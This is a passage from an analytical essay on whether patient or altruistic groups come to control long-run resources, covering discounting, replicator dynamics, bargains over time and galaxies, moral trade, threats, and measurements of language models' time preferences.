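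People who expect to live for millennia have a selfish reason to look ahead because, as *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues, they need the future to be a good place to live. They would still prefer investments whose benefits they could keep for themselves, and those investments would do nothing for people not yet born. But they might also pay for new technology, which everyone else could use too, because they would live long enough to enjoy the growth it brought.

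However, even immortals can put the short run first, as Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias. An immortal who discounts at 3% a year gives their life 200 years from now less than 0.3% of the weight they give to today. They may also satisfy their wants quickly, unless, for example, they want identical copies of themselves in bliss and think 2,000 copies are twice as good as 1,000.

That example comes from Forethought, which also imagines people who collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have. Trammell told Patel that some people might have liked to live for ever and fill the universe with monuments to themselves, a preference he called weird but not hypothetical. Such people may have an advantage over altruists, because they never face an urgent appeal to spend their money on somebody else.

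Forethought sees little sign so far that the rich turn to altruism once they have satisfied their selfish wants. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Hanson suspects that even people who say they care about the distant future mostly talk about it to show their associates what they value. He notes on Overcoming Bias that they argue about what they want and pay little attention to the competitors who could stop them from getting it. If he is right, the moral views people profess are a poor guide to what their savings will be used for.

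Forethought also guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear values, who always want more resources, as in the whole population. If one person in 100 is an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of those with linear values. If everyone with linear values were equally rich and equally patient, and their combined wealth outgrew everyone else's, the altruists' share of all resources would settle at about a tenth. This would be just enough for Christiano's factor of 10, but only if the altruists agreed with one another.

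### How patient are AI systems?

AI systems might have long-term aims, and researchers have begun to measure how much today's language models discount future rewards. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found discount rates 3 to 8 times lower than people's. Under the formula usually used in such tests, people value a payment half as much if it is 77 days away, while the models would do so if it were about 230 to 620 days away. Even the lowest of these rates cuts the value of a payment due in a year by 37%, so these models are patient only compared with people in the same kind of test.

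The results also varied with the prompt and the model. Asking a small model to reason step by step made it less patient, but asking a model twice its size to do so made it more patient. In another test, the smaller model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Even when told that only the next one to five years mattered, it chose the ten-year option about half the time. The strongest commercial models nearly always chose correctly. *EconEvals* (2025) tested 16 models on choices between $100 now and more money later, and found that newer models chose more consistently.

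Developers may be able to set a model's patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a signal to the small model's internal activity, which multiplied its odds of preferring a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4. If this works for more capable systems, an AI's patience will at first depend on what its makers or owners want.

An AI's patience may also depend on how fast it runs. Hanson suggests putting slow "ems", or digital copies of human minds, in charge of long-term choices, because they would naturally look further ahead. Suppose a mind discounts the future by 3% for every year it experiences. At a hundredth of human speed, it would discount by only 0.03% per calendar year. At a hundred times human speed, it would experience a century in one calendar year, so it would value a payment due in a year at about a twentieth of its amount. Fast AI systems could therefore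 be very impatient, unless they discount by calendar time or not at all.

Some patient machines might have no aim beyond spreading. Patel's example is a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. It always has a use for another solar system, because each one lets it reach others.

### Altruists and fanatics

Crawford's paper models competition between patient groups with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

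change in a group's share = its share × (its propagation rate − the average propagation rate).

The propagation rate measures how quickly a group gains members, by having children or by persuading others. A group's share of the population grows if its rate is above average and shrinks if it is below. A time step can be a year, a decade or a generation.

If altruists make up 1% of the population, everyone else thinks only about the short term, and the altruists' rate is 10% higher, the altruists must eventually take over. Crawford says they reach 5% of the population within 7 steps, but the equation gives about 16.5. They reach 50% after 46 steps and 99% after 92. For a 50% advantage, Crawford correctly gives about 5 steps to reach 10% of the population and 10 steps to reach 60%.

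The arithmetic is the same as in the two-owner example. If each step is a year, a 50% advantage is 25 times the two-point difference in that example. Saving alone could hardly produce such an advantage, though a successful conversion campaign might for a while.

Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the long run but have very different aims. The altruists have a rate of 1.5, the fanatics 1.8 and everyone else 1. The equation gives these shares:

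| Step | Altruists | Fanatics | Short-term thinkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.01% |

The altruists gain on the short-term thinkers throughout, but the fanatics grow faster, so the altruists' share peaks at just over 20% and then falls. An observer at step 4 would see altruism spreading quickly and might expect it to win.

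Crawford thinks it implausible that any group of fanatics would stay ahead forever. In his appendix, altruists start with 5% of the population and ten fanatical groups share the rest. The altruists' growth rate is always 1.5, while the fanatical groups take turns having a rate of 2 and have a rate of 0.8 the rest of the time. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but by the time each has had one turn, the altruists have about 95% of the population.

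Crawford cites the Crusades, Nazism and Maoism as evidence that fanatical movements spread quickly in times of fear and upheaval, when people want a simple creed and a strong group. Such movements can also seize power without many followers. Altruists may reason better and cooperate more readily, which would give each of them more influence. The model can't show which of these advantages is larger, because its users have to supply the propagation rates. Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to put probabilities on them.

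### Would altruists hesitate?

Altruists could lose influence even to people who don't care about the distant future. Crawford argues that altruists may avoid drastic action because they care about how many people a mistake would harm, know they can't predict the consequences, and suspect that further reflection would change their values. Someone pursuing short-term goals has fewer such doubts and may still affect the distant future. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

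This caution hurts altruists more in some kinds of competition than in others. It needn't stop them from saving, and people who are unsure what to value have a good reason to keep their money until they know more. Caution is riskier where early, bold action decides who controls the future, as in a race to settle space or a struggle to write a permanent constitution. Others might take control while altruists wait for better information.

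Altruists who acted in time could still fail. Crawford notes that they might not manage to give a powerful AI their values, or might succeed and later regret the values they gave it.

### Patient values and patient conduct

Those who save accumulate wealth, whatever their reasons for saving. Suppose a founder leaves 1% of all wealth to a trust that pays the heirs 1% of the fund each year, while everyone else spends 3% of their wealth. After 230 years the trust owns half of everything, just as the patient owner did. But the heirs may discount the future at 10% a year and spend each payment on parties. They would have emptied the fund long ago if the trust had let them. Although the trust behaves patiently, the money it pays out serves impatient values.

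Today's AI systems can already follow such instructions in simple cases. In part of the *EconEvals* test, researchers told the models which interest rate, from 1% to 20%, a user wanted them to apply, and the models made the right choice at least 90% of the time. This suggests that a capable AI manager could save at whatever rate its owner set, for any purpose.

People with patient values may also have good reasons to spend now. Suppose a charity cares equally about lives at all dates and has $1 million, and saving a life costs $5,000. It can save 200 lives today. If it waits 50 years while its money earns 5% a year and the cost of saving a life rises by 6% a year, it will save only about 125. The charity should therefore spend everything now, even though this leaves it with no wealth in the long run. The same is true of altruists who think that money spent this decade could prevent human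 extinction.

Christiano's argument is less secure than the theorems about saving. Selection among owners of wealth favours patient behaviour, but that behaviour can benefit impatient heirs, and people who care greatly about the future may have spent their money much earlier.

### Could discounting be right?

Discounting may be morally right, even though selection seems likely to remove it. Forethought raises this possibility in one sentence: "Perhaps it's right to discount future value!" If so, the future would go to people who were making a moral mistake by not discounting.

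One argument for discounting is that people may owe more to their own children than to strangers, and more to their grandchildren than to remote descendants. This supports discounting by closeness rather than by date. Someone born in 500 years is hardly less of a stranger than someone born in 1,000, so the discount should grow quickly over the next few generations and then level off. That pattern is open to Ramsey's objection that successors would want to undo their predecessors' plans.

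The success of patient owners would not be good evidence about how much future people matter, because selection would favour patience whether or not it was a virtue. Evolution may likewise have favoured impatience in animals, so the natural appeal of discounting is not good evidence either.

How bad the mistake would be depends on whether people should discount from today or from their own time. If everyone, whenever they live, should discount from today at 3% a year, and welfare stayed level, everything after the next 230 years would make up only about a thousandth of the total value. It would then matter little that the patient owned the world by that point. But if people at every date should give extra weight to those alive at the time, the patient would be wrong in every century, because they would always save resources that should have gone to people then alive. Competition would not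 correct the mistake, since any owner who recognised it and began to spend more would lose wealth relative to those who had not.

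## Bargains that divide time

Patient owners can buy control of the later years from people who care little about them, rather than wait for everyone else to spend their fortunes. Forethought suggests that people who don't discount the future might gain control of it much faster through such trades than through saving. The impatient would deliberately give up the distant future in exchange for having more now.

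### Selling the later years

Suppose two sides each own half of an economy that produces 100 units of consumption a year. Both have a curvature of 1, but one discounts at 1% and the other at 3%. If they don't trade, each consumes 50 units every year. The impatient side would rather consume more now and less later, and the patient side is willing to trade.

To find where the swapping stops, compare what each side would give today for a further unit in year t. At a curvature of 1, a further unit is worth 1/c to a side that consumes c, and a delay of t years multiplies its worth by e^(−ρt). As long as the two sides would give different amounts, both can gain from another trade. They would give the same amount for every future year only if

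share of consumption in year t = w × e^(−ρt) / (the sum of w × e^(−ρt) over both sides).

The weight w reflects how good a bargain a side made at the start. In a market with many traders, it equals the side's discount rate times its wealth, because owners with a curvature of 1 spend a fraction ρ of their wealth each year. Here the two sides are equally rich, so the patient side's weight is a third of the other's, and it starts with a quarter of all consumption.

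| Year | Patient side consumes | Impatient side consumes | Discount rate of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 2.5% |
| 55 | 50 | 50 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 71 | 29 | 1.6% |
| 200 | 95 | 5 | 1.1% |
| 300 | 99 | 1 | 1.0% |

The patient side lends for 55 years and collects after that. By year 200, the impatient side is handing over 45 of its 50 units. Yet judged on the day they make the bargain, both sides do better than with a fixed half-and-half split. The gain is equivalent to consuming 10% more every year for the patient side and 15% more for the impatient side.

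Total output doesn't appear in the formula, so the shares would be the same in a growing economy or if the two sides were using up a finite stock. If the stock were 100 units that neither grew nor decayed, each side could take 50 and use them at its own pace. The patient side would use 0.5 units in the first year and the impatient side 1.5. After 55 years both would be using about 0.29 a year, and after a century the patient side would again account for 71% of consumption. Neither side would need a loan, because each would hold its whole share from the start.

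If both sides have linear values, the change is abrupt. In the economy that produces 100 units a year, the impatient side would consume everything for the first 46 years and the patient side everything after that. The gains over an even split would rise to 50% for the impatient side and 26% for the patient one. *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) gives a similar example. With discount rates of 5% and 20% and a curvature of 0.1, nearly all consumption switches from one person to the other after about nine years.

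### Who gets the better price?

In the example with a curvature of 1, a unit delivered in year 200 trades for about 0.036 units today. Before any trade, the impatient side would have accepted as little as 0.0025 units today for that future unit, and the patient side would have offered as much as 0.135. A market with many traders sets an exchange rate between these limits, but two sides that can trade only with each other have to negotiate one.

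The whole bargain leaves the two sides a lot to negotiate, because the patient side could start with anywhere from 21% to 32% of consumption. At 32%, the patient side gets all the gain, equivalent to 24% more consumption every year. At 21%, the impatient side gets all the gain, equivalent to 26% more.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what happens when two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and get nothing until they agree. Whoever makes an offer needs to give the other only as much as the other would get by refusing and waiting. Waiting costs an impatient person more, so they will accept less. If offers follow one another quickly,

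patient person's share = other's discount rate / (sum of both discount rates).

With discount rates of 1% and 3%, the patient person gets 75% of the money.

This advantage exists only when delay postpones the gain, so it is strong when the impatient side wants to consume more this year. If the two sides are negotiating over resources that nobody can reach for centuries, another year of talks doesn't postpone either side's gain. Better terms also change the timing more than the final outcome. The patient side's share of consumption passes 50% after 39 years if it dictates the terms and after 67 years if the impatient side does, but it approaches 100% either way.

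### The group becomes more patient

The last column of the table shows the rate at which the two sides together would discount later consumption. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that a group's rate is a weighted average of its members' rates, with more weight on members who more easily tolerate changes in their consumption. At a curvature of 1, each member's weight is their share of consumption, so the group's rate falls towards the lowest individual rate as the most patient members consume a larger share. Heal and Millner find the same in *Discounting Under Disagreement* for a group that shares a productive resource and divides the output efficiently.

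In another of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, people discount at many different rates, averaging 5%, and have a curvature of 2. The group's discount rate after t years is 3 / (t + 40). It starts at 7.5%, because impatient people do most of the early consuming, and falls to 5% after 20 years and 2.1% after a century.

In this example, a moderately patient person who discounts at 3% consumes more each year for 60 years, until the group's discount rate has fallen to 3%. After that, the person consumes less each year as wealth passes to more patient people.

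### Bargains without a court

Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that everyone can commit to the whole plan at the start. Without a court to enforce a bargain, people keep their side only while they expect to gain from doing so. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, studied two players who face the same situation repeatedly. If the players differ in patience, they can both do better than equally patient players could, by trading early payoffs for later ones. But many of these trades would break down, no matter how patient the players are.

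*Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs with unequal discounting* (Sugaya, 2015) explains that efficient plans favour the impatient player first and the patient player later. Such a plan can last only if, at every date, both players expect at least as much from the rest of it as they could secure for themselves.

The bargain between the two sides in the table fails this test early if either can return to an even split whenever it likes. The impatient side would want to return after about 16 years. It would still be getting 68% of consumption then, but it would prefer half of consumption forever to the rest of the plan. A patient side that foresaw this would lend nothing. If the impatient side could secure only a tenth of consumption by leaving, it would stay for about 130 years.

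In a laboratory, such trades can work very well. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) had 204 people play a game in pairs. In each round, a pair could coordinate to give one player 6 points and the other 1, but if they failed, both got nothing. The experimenters created impatience by giving each player some probability of dropping out after every round, without telling them when it happened. Players could chat before the game but not during it.

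When both players had a 90% chance of continuing, 91% of pairs took turns getting the 6 points. When one had a 90% chance and the other 30%, 93% of pairs gave the 6 points to the impatient player for the first two or three rounds and to the patient player in all later ones. Compared with taking turns, giving the impatient player the first three rounds raises that player's expected score from 6.9 to 8.4 points and the patient player's from 34 to 46.

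In this version of the game, no pair that agreed on such a plan broke it, but the impatient players had little reason to. They still got 1 point a round under the plan and would probably have got nothing by refusing to coordinate. The game was also short, and the same people made and carried out each agreement.

### Decisions that everyone shares

A country can't give its patient citizens one climate and its impatient citizens another. When everyone has to live with the same outcome, the two sides can't divide it and have to agree on a common plan.

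*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a couple, Constantine and Patience, who choose whatever gives them the greatest total satisfaction. Constantine values satisfaction tomorrow at half its value today, and Patience values it at 80%. They can each have 10 units of satisfaction today or 15 tomorrow. Taking 10 today is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to them, and waiting for 15 is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10 today. If the choice is between 10 tomorrow and 15 the day after, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait. But when tomorrow comes, they face the first choice again and change their minds.

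Each of them is perfectly consistent alone. Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem affects any collective rule that respects unanimous preferences, unless it follows the wishes of only one person. Voting doesn't help, because majorities can go round in circles. Suppose three voters multiply the value of a benefit by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively for each year of delay. They are choosing between three plans:

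- Plan A provides 10 units now.
- Plan B provides 9 now and 3.9 in two years.
- Plan C provides 8 now and 4.2 next year.

A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) reply that groups can be consistent if they let their members' influence change over time. Jackson and Yariv assume in their proof that a group weighs its members' wishes the same way at every date. Millner and Heal show that a group keeps to its joint plan only if each member's weight is multiplied by that member's discount factor every period and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one.

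Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, so on the second day Constantine should have 38% of the say and Patience 62%. Waiting is then worth 15 × (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.8), or about 10.3. That is more than 10, so they keep to their plan. After ten days, Constantine's weight is below 1%. A group that wants its shared plans to last must therefore give control to its most patient members over time, much as wealth in a market passes to the most patient people.

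People who can divide an asset may do better to avoid making joint decisions about it. Millner and Heal's *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts* compares dividing consumption efficiently with voting on a common plan. If people can commit to long-term plans, everyone does at least as well under division as under voting.

### Who pays for a shared cause?

Donors to a common cause benefit from one another's spending, but each controls their own money. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) studies private funders who differ in patience. In the simplest cases, only the impatient funders spend early on, and only the patient ones spend later.

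A numerical example shows why. Two donors each have 100 units to spend on the same cause. The patient donor discounts at 1% a year and the impatient donor at 3%. Their money earns no return, and the cause has a curvature of 1. If each takes the other's plans as given, the impatient donor starts by spending 4 units a year and spends 3% less each year, until the money runs out after 46 years. The patient donor then starts spending 1 unit a year and spends 1% less each year. The patient donor waits because they value a unit spent in the first 46 years less than one spent later, when the cause has less money.

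The impatient donor takes advantage of this by spending faster. If nobody else supported the cause, that donor would start at only 3 units a year, to leave something for later, but the patient donor will pay for the later years. The impatient donor might even run out of money on purpose, so that the patient donor has to take over sooner. In the example, the impatient donor's best plan is then to start at about 5 units a year and stop after 31 years. Trammell calls this a "first-mover advantage" for the less patient.

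In this situation, patient donors still end up with all the remaining money, but they have less influence over the cause than you would expect from their wealth. They could offer to fund part of the early work if the impatient donor agrees to spend more slowly. That agreement would need enforcing too, since the impatient donor could take the money and keep spending quickly.

### Heirs who never agreed

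In the original bargain, the impatient side receives its benefits first, so nearly all the risk of a broken promise falls on the patient side. That risk grows when the people who made the bargain die, because the impatient side's successors inherit the debts but not the early consumption.

The impatient side's founders would have given up later consumption in return for relatively little early consumption. In an economy with steady output, someone who discounts at 3% gives everything after the first century only 5% of the total weight, compared with 37% for someone who discounts at 1%. But the impatient side's successors in year 100 care about that year as much as the founders cared about their own time. They get 29% of consumption under the bargain and would get 50% without it.

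Millner and Heal use two stories to show how differently people might judge a request to start again. In the first, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal sums. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, someone who looks only at what is left takes some of Bertha's savings and gives them to Ada. Most people would think this unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed her share.

In the other story, a nation finds enough oil to last for generations, and citizens disagree about how much to leave for later. Each generation decides afresh, and people who are dead or not yet born have no say. Millner and Heal think such a nation would probably not change how it weighs patient and impatient opinions, so patient citizens would never gain the growing influence that a consistent plan requires.

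The heirs of an impatient side are formally in the same position as Ada, but they are new people, like the citizens in the second story. They can say that they never spent the money or signed anything. The patient side's heirs can reply that their founders went without for 55 years to pay for what the heirs now hold.

Holding a physical stock instead of promises protects the patient side only partly. In the example with 100 storable units, the patient side would have 18 of its 50 units left after a century, and the impatient side would have 2.5. A government that then divided the total equally would take 43% of the patient side's remaining stock. Even if the impatient side's successors had little wealth by then, they might make up half of the voters or soldiers.

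The patient side could make the bargain safer by asking for less. In the economy that produces 100 units a year, the two sides could agree that the impatient side's share would never fall below 20% of consumption, a level it would otherwise reach after 124 years. This would cut the patient side's gain from 10% to about 6%. Without something like the "iron-clad contracts" that Forethought hopes superintelligence will make possible, the impatient side's successors would keep to the agreement only if they couldn't get more than 20% by breaking it. The guaranteed share must therefore match what they could take, and if that is half of everything, the patient side gains nothing from the bargain.

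## Bargains that divide space

In a bargain over time, the patient side gives up resources first and then depends on later generations to give it resources in return. Two groups that divide space can avoid much of that risk, because each takes different places and neither has to give the other anything afterwards. They may also have much more to gain, because nearly all reachable resources are so far away that only extremely patient owners would want them.

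### Distance as delay

The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so people who set out today can't use its stars for at least 2.5 million years. An owner who discounts at 1% a year multiplies the value of whatever happens there by e^(−25,000), a decimal with more than 10,000 zeros before its first nonzero digit. At 0.001% a year, the factor is e^(−25), or about one part in 70 billion. At that rate, 20 billion galaxies at Andromeda's distance would together count for less than a third as much as one galaxy here.

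Even the patient owner in earlier examples would therefore part with Andromeda for almost nothing. Most other galaxies are much further away. If a galaxy takes 30 billion years to reach, an owner will value it at least a third as much as one at home only if they discount at no more than about one 30-billionth a year. The natural buyers of distant galaxies are therefore people who don't discount at all.

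Distance works like delay only for owners who discount by calendar time. Clocks on a very fast ship run slowly, so a traveller could in principle reach Andromeda after living through only 100 years. But Toby Ord (2021) points out in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the energy needed to launch a ship rises in proportion to this slowing. A 100-year trip would take about 25,000 times the energy contained in the ship's mass. A digital mind could use less energy by switching itself off for the journey instead. If it discounted only the years it experienced, it might want Andromeda as much as a home nearby.

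### How much there is to divide

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves here today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord puts the limit at galaxies now 16.5 billion light years away, and the calculations in *Cosmological horizons* (Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin, 2025) imply 16.6 billion. Ord estimates that about 17.5 billion galaxies lie within this distance, which he rounds to 20 billion because the count is so uncertain.

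Slower ships would reach far fewer galaxies, because volume rises with the cube of distance. At a tenth of the speed of light, colonists could reach about 20 million, a thousandth of the number reachable at close to light speed. The limit also depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Ord assumes that its density will stay constant. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to how many galaxies colonists could reach.

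About three galaxies become unreachable every year, but even a million-year delay would lose only about 0.02% of the total. People who don't discount the future could therefore spend thousands of years agreeing on a division, provided nobody else left early and took the best places.

Some people would give up distant galaxies even if they didn't discount the future, because they want resources they can use at home. A ship that leaves Earth today at nearly the speed of light can return only from the nearer half of the reachable distance, which contains an eighth of the reachable volume. It can't send even a message back from the rest.

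### What buyers would pay

Suppose everyone owns an equal share of the distant galaxies and of all other wealth, and 1% of people have linear values and don't discount. The other 99% care so little about the galaxies that they would sell their shares at almost any price. If the 1% act as a single buyer, they can get all the galaxies for a token payment.

If the buyers compete, each will keep bidding until the money could do more for their values elsewhere. At most they will hand over all their other wealth, which would make the sellers about 1% richer. Competition changes how much the sellers receive, but the buyers' share of the galaxies still rises from 1% to 100%. If the buyers began with 20% of everything, competition could make the sellers up to 25% richer, and the buyers' holdings would grow only fivefold.

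Even sellers who don't care about galaxies can charge a good price for them. Someone who discounts at 3% will hold on to a claim to a galaxy if they expect its price to rise faster than the value of their other investments.

Buyers would pay less if they doubted that anyone would respect their claims. *On owning galaxies* blames "a huge lack of imagination" for the belief that people will soon be able to trade AI shares for galaxies. If property rights don't survive advanced AI, these claims are worthless. A very low price could also make claims less secure, since later generations might cancel a sale that had transferred billions of galaxies for next to nothing. Buyers may therefore want to pay more than they have to.

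### Trade between moral views

A moral trade is an exchange that makes the world better by the moral views of everyone involved. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of Victoria, who worries about farm animals, and Paul, who worries about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they care about much more.

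People can trade even when they disagree completely about an issue. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to give the money to Oxfam instead.

Ord's own definition is wider and includes "mixed" trades, in which one side gains morally and the other gains only comfort or money. Most sales of galaxies by impatient people to altruists would be mixed trades.

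Forethought imagines a moral trade that divides the reachable galaxies between two groups. Most people want a good society by ordinary standards, while a smaller group of utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. The utilitarians give up only one galaxy in 20 billion, and the majority has billions of stars for its society. Both groups get a future nearly as good as possible by their own standards.

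### Which views gain most

The table shows what two groups could achieve if each began with half of the resources. The percentages are relative to what each group could achieve if it controlled all the resources.

| The two views | Without a bargain | With a bargain |
|---|---|---|
| One values only the Milky Way, the other only distant galaxies | 50% and 50% | 100% and 100% |
| One needs a single galaxy, the other is linear | 100% and 50% | 100% and nearly 100% |
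| Both are linear, but a shared use is 90% as good for each | 50% and 50% | 90% and 90% |
| Both are linear, with no good shared use | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

A group that needs only one galaxy gains nothing from the bargain in the second row, because it already has all it wants. The linear group would have to offer it something extra, such as first choice of location. The linear group should give up little by doing so, but the other group could also refuse without losing much.

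Groups can share resources when one use serves both their aims. In Forethought's example, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, so they create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group values outcomes in proportion to the resources devoted to its preferred use, and score the shared use for each group as a percentage of the value of that preferred use. Sharing then beats dividing only if the two percentages add up to more than 100. A compromise that scored 30% for each group would be worse than splitting the resources.

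A good compromise can help even a tiny minority. Suppose one group has 99% of the resources, the other has 1%, and a shared use of resources is 90% as good for each group as its own preferred use. The groups could devote 10% of all resources to the shared use and let the majority use the rest as it likes. The majority would still achieve 99% of what it could achieve with all the resources, and the minority would achieve 9% instead of 1%.

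Nobody can be sure that a distant galaxy isn't already occupied by aliens, so groups with different attitudes to risk can also gain from trade. Suppose a group needs only one galaxy and has claims to two, each with an independent 60% chance of being empty. It has an 84% chance of getting at least one. A linear group would swap a galaxy that is certainly empty for both claims, since it could expect to get 1.2 galaxies from them. The first group would then be certain to have the one it needs.

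### When both sides want everything

Two groups with linear values that don't discount have few of these opportunities. Neither prefers near galaxies to far ones or early use to late use, and neither ever has enough resources. If one gives up a galaxy, it wants at least a galaxy's worth of resources in return. Using the same resources to serve both groups is unlikely to help, because the best way to serve each group's values is probably very specific.

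Forethought warns that apparently similar views may be the hardest to reconcile. For example, Annie and Bob might both value worship but disagree about which god to worship, and nobody can worship both at once. They could probably each gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with each other.

How much altruists can gain therefore depends on how many other people have linear values. On Forethought's earlier guess, if altruists are 1% of all people, they are about 10% of those with linear values. If everyone is equally rich and the linear groups buy all the distant galaxies, the altruists' share of those galaxies rises from 1% to about 10%. But the other linear groups then own the rest and have no reason to sell.

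The altruists' share would be smaller if many more people came to have linear values. Forethought thinks this could happen as people reflect with the help of AI, or as they become rich enough to satisfy their other wants. If half of all people had linear values, the altruists would get only 2%.

Linear groups can still gain by avoiding a fight. If each would otherwise use 40% of its half on weapons or a race for territory, an agreement raises what each can achieve from 30% to 50% of what it could with all of space. Groups that care only about their own projects can also combine their resources and toss a coin to choose which project to pursue, as Ord suggests in a similar case. If together they could achieve three times as much as either could alone, each could expect 1.5 times what it would achieve alone.

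Selfish people with linear values may share a weak moral concern, which gives them another reason to cooperate. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that people could gain a lot by agreeing to all contribute to something they all want for moral reasons. Suppose 1,000 people each own a galaxy. Each person values their own galaxy at 1 if they use it selfishly, and any galaxy at 0.01 if its owner uses it to create happy lives. Nobody would switch alone, but if all 1,000 switched, each would value the result at 10.

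### Keeping a bargain across light years

A simple division of galaxies needs little checking, as long as owners can defend what they hold. An exchange of services is much harder to monitor. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Earl on Earth agrees to create blissful minds if Andy in Andromeda runs copies of Earl. From a distance, computers running copies of Earl may look the same as computers running anything else. Even if Earl could tell the difference, evidence of cheating would take more than two million years to reach him.

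For more distant partners, the news would never arrive. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) finds that if colonists spread at about 26% of the speed of light, half of the space they finally settle can never signal home. The geometry gives

share of settled space that can signal home = 1 / (1 + v)³,

where v is the colonists' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The share is 75% at a tenth of the speed of light and 12.5% at the speed of light. Faster colonists reach more galaxies, but people at home can check on a smaller proportion of them.

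Forethought suggests putting an AI "nightwatchman" on every ship, with enough power to enforce a short code of rules wherever the ship lands. It could also enforce contracts between distant partners. Identical nightwatchmen might all share a flaw, but using different designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. The nightwatchmen might also have to watch every large industrial facility. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed code.

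Ord's traders also have a problem that no inspector can solve. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Someone who doesn't care about animals might even start eating meat, hoping that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Similarly, an owner might announce plans to dismantle a beautiful group of stars only because others would pay to save it.

### Threats

A person who makes a threat offers to refrain from something they would have no reason to do except to extract a payment. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 50 units of resources, and Alice can use one unit to create suffering that Bob thinks is as bad as losing ten of his own. If Bob believes she will do it, he might pay her up to ten units not to. Whether he pays all ten or lets her carry out the threat, he ends up with the equivalent of 40 units. He would have had 50 if Alice hadn't existed, and more than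 50 after an ordinary trade with her.

If everyone knew that Bob would never give in, Alice would only waste a unit by carrying out her threat. But she may misjudge him, or carry it out to make her next threat more believable. Forethought stresses that even a few such cases could destroy much of the future's value. On Bob's view, if people used 5% of all resources to carry out threats like Alice's and the other 95% well, the result would be worth 95 − 50, or 45% of the best possible, and if they used about 9% on threats, no value would be left.

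Easily satisfied views can be even more vulnerable. Suppose a view counts good things only up to a limit but counts every bad thing. One galaxy full of suffering might then outweigh everything good in the other 20 billion.

Threats work best against people who care about what happens everywhere. Someone who cares only about the Milky Way has little reason to pay to prevent suffering a billion light years away, but an impartial altruist cares about it as much as suffering nearby. Forethought adds that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

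The nightwatchmen's code would forbid anyone to create vast amounts of suffering, which would rule out the worst threats. But in an earlier essay, Forethought doubts that groups with different values would necessarily agree to such a ban or keep it in place.

### Bans, power and starting shares

The power to forbid suffering everywhere could also be used to forbid other things. Suppose 90% of people mildly dislike filling distant galaxies with digital minds, while 10% think nothing could be better. In a market, the minority could buy the galaxies and pay the majority a little for its discomfort. If the majority can ban the project by vote, the minority may lose nearly everything it hoped for, because each vote counts the same however much the voter cares. Forethought considers such bans a major obstacle to a good future.

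Concentrated power would be another obstacle to such bargains. People who hold a view can trade a small share of resources for a large one, but only if they have a share to begin with. If one person in 100 holds a particular view, and ten people chosen at random control everything, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them holds it. With 1,000 people in control, at least one almost certainly does.

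The timing of a bargain can matter as much as who takes part. Suppose someone values a comfortable life at 100 and each 1% of the distant galaxies at 1. If they are poor and own half the galaxies, they will trade all of them for comfort, which is worth twice as much to them. If they are already comfortable, they will want something else worth 50 in return. Buyers therefore do better if they bargain before everyone is rich, when sellers will accept less.

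That prospect worries critics of a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, people receive claims to space that they can sell, and some buy up others' galaxies. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the wealth people happened to have when advanced AI arrived would then determine their position forever. A thousand galaxies could sustain a mind for about a thousand times as long as one galaxy could, so the poor would die much sooner. The essay compares the plan to the sale of Russian state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ordinary people received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had taken control.

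The essay suggests forbidding people to sell or lease their galaxies, or giving out only the nearest regions now and the rest in later rounds. Waiting for later rounds would waste few resources, because little moves out of reach in a million years. One reader points out that people could copy themselves to claim more in each round. The essay's response is that the rules could count all of a person's copies as one person. A ban on sales would protect people from selling too cheaply, but it would also block the trades that could raise the altruists' share from 1% to 10%.

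## Lock-in and the survival of other values

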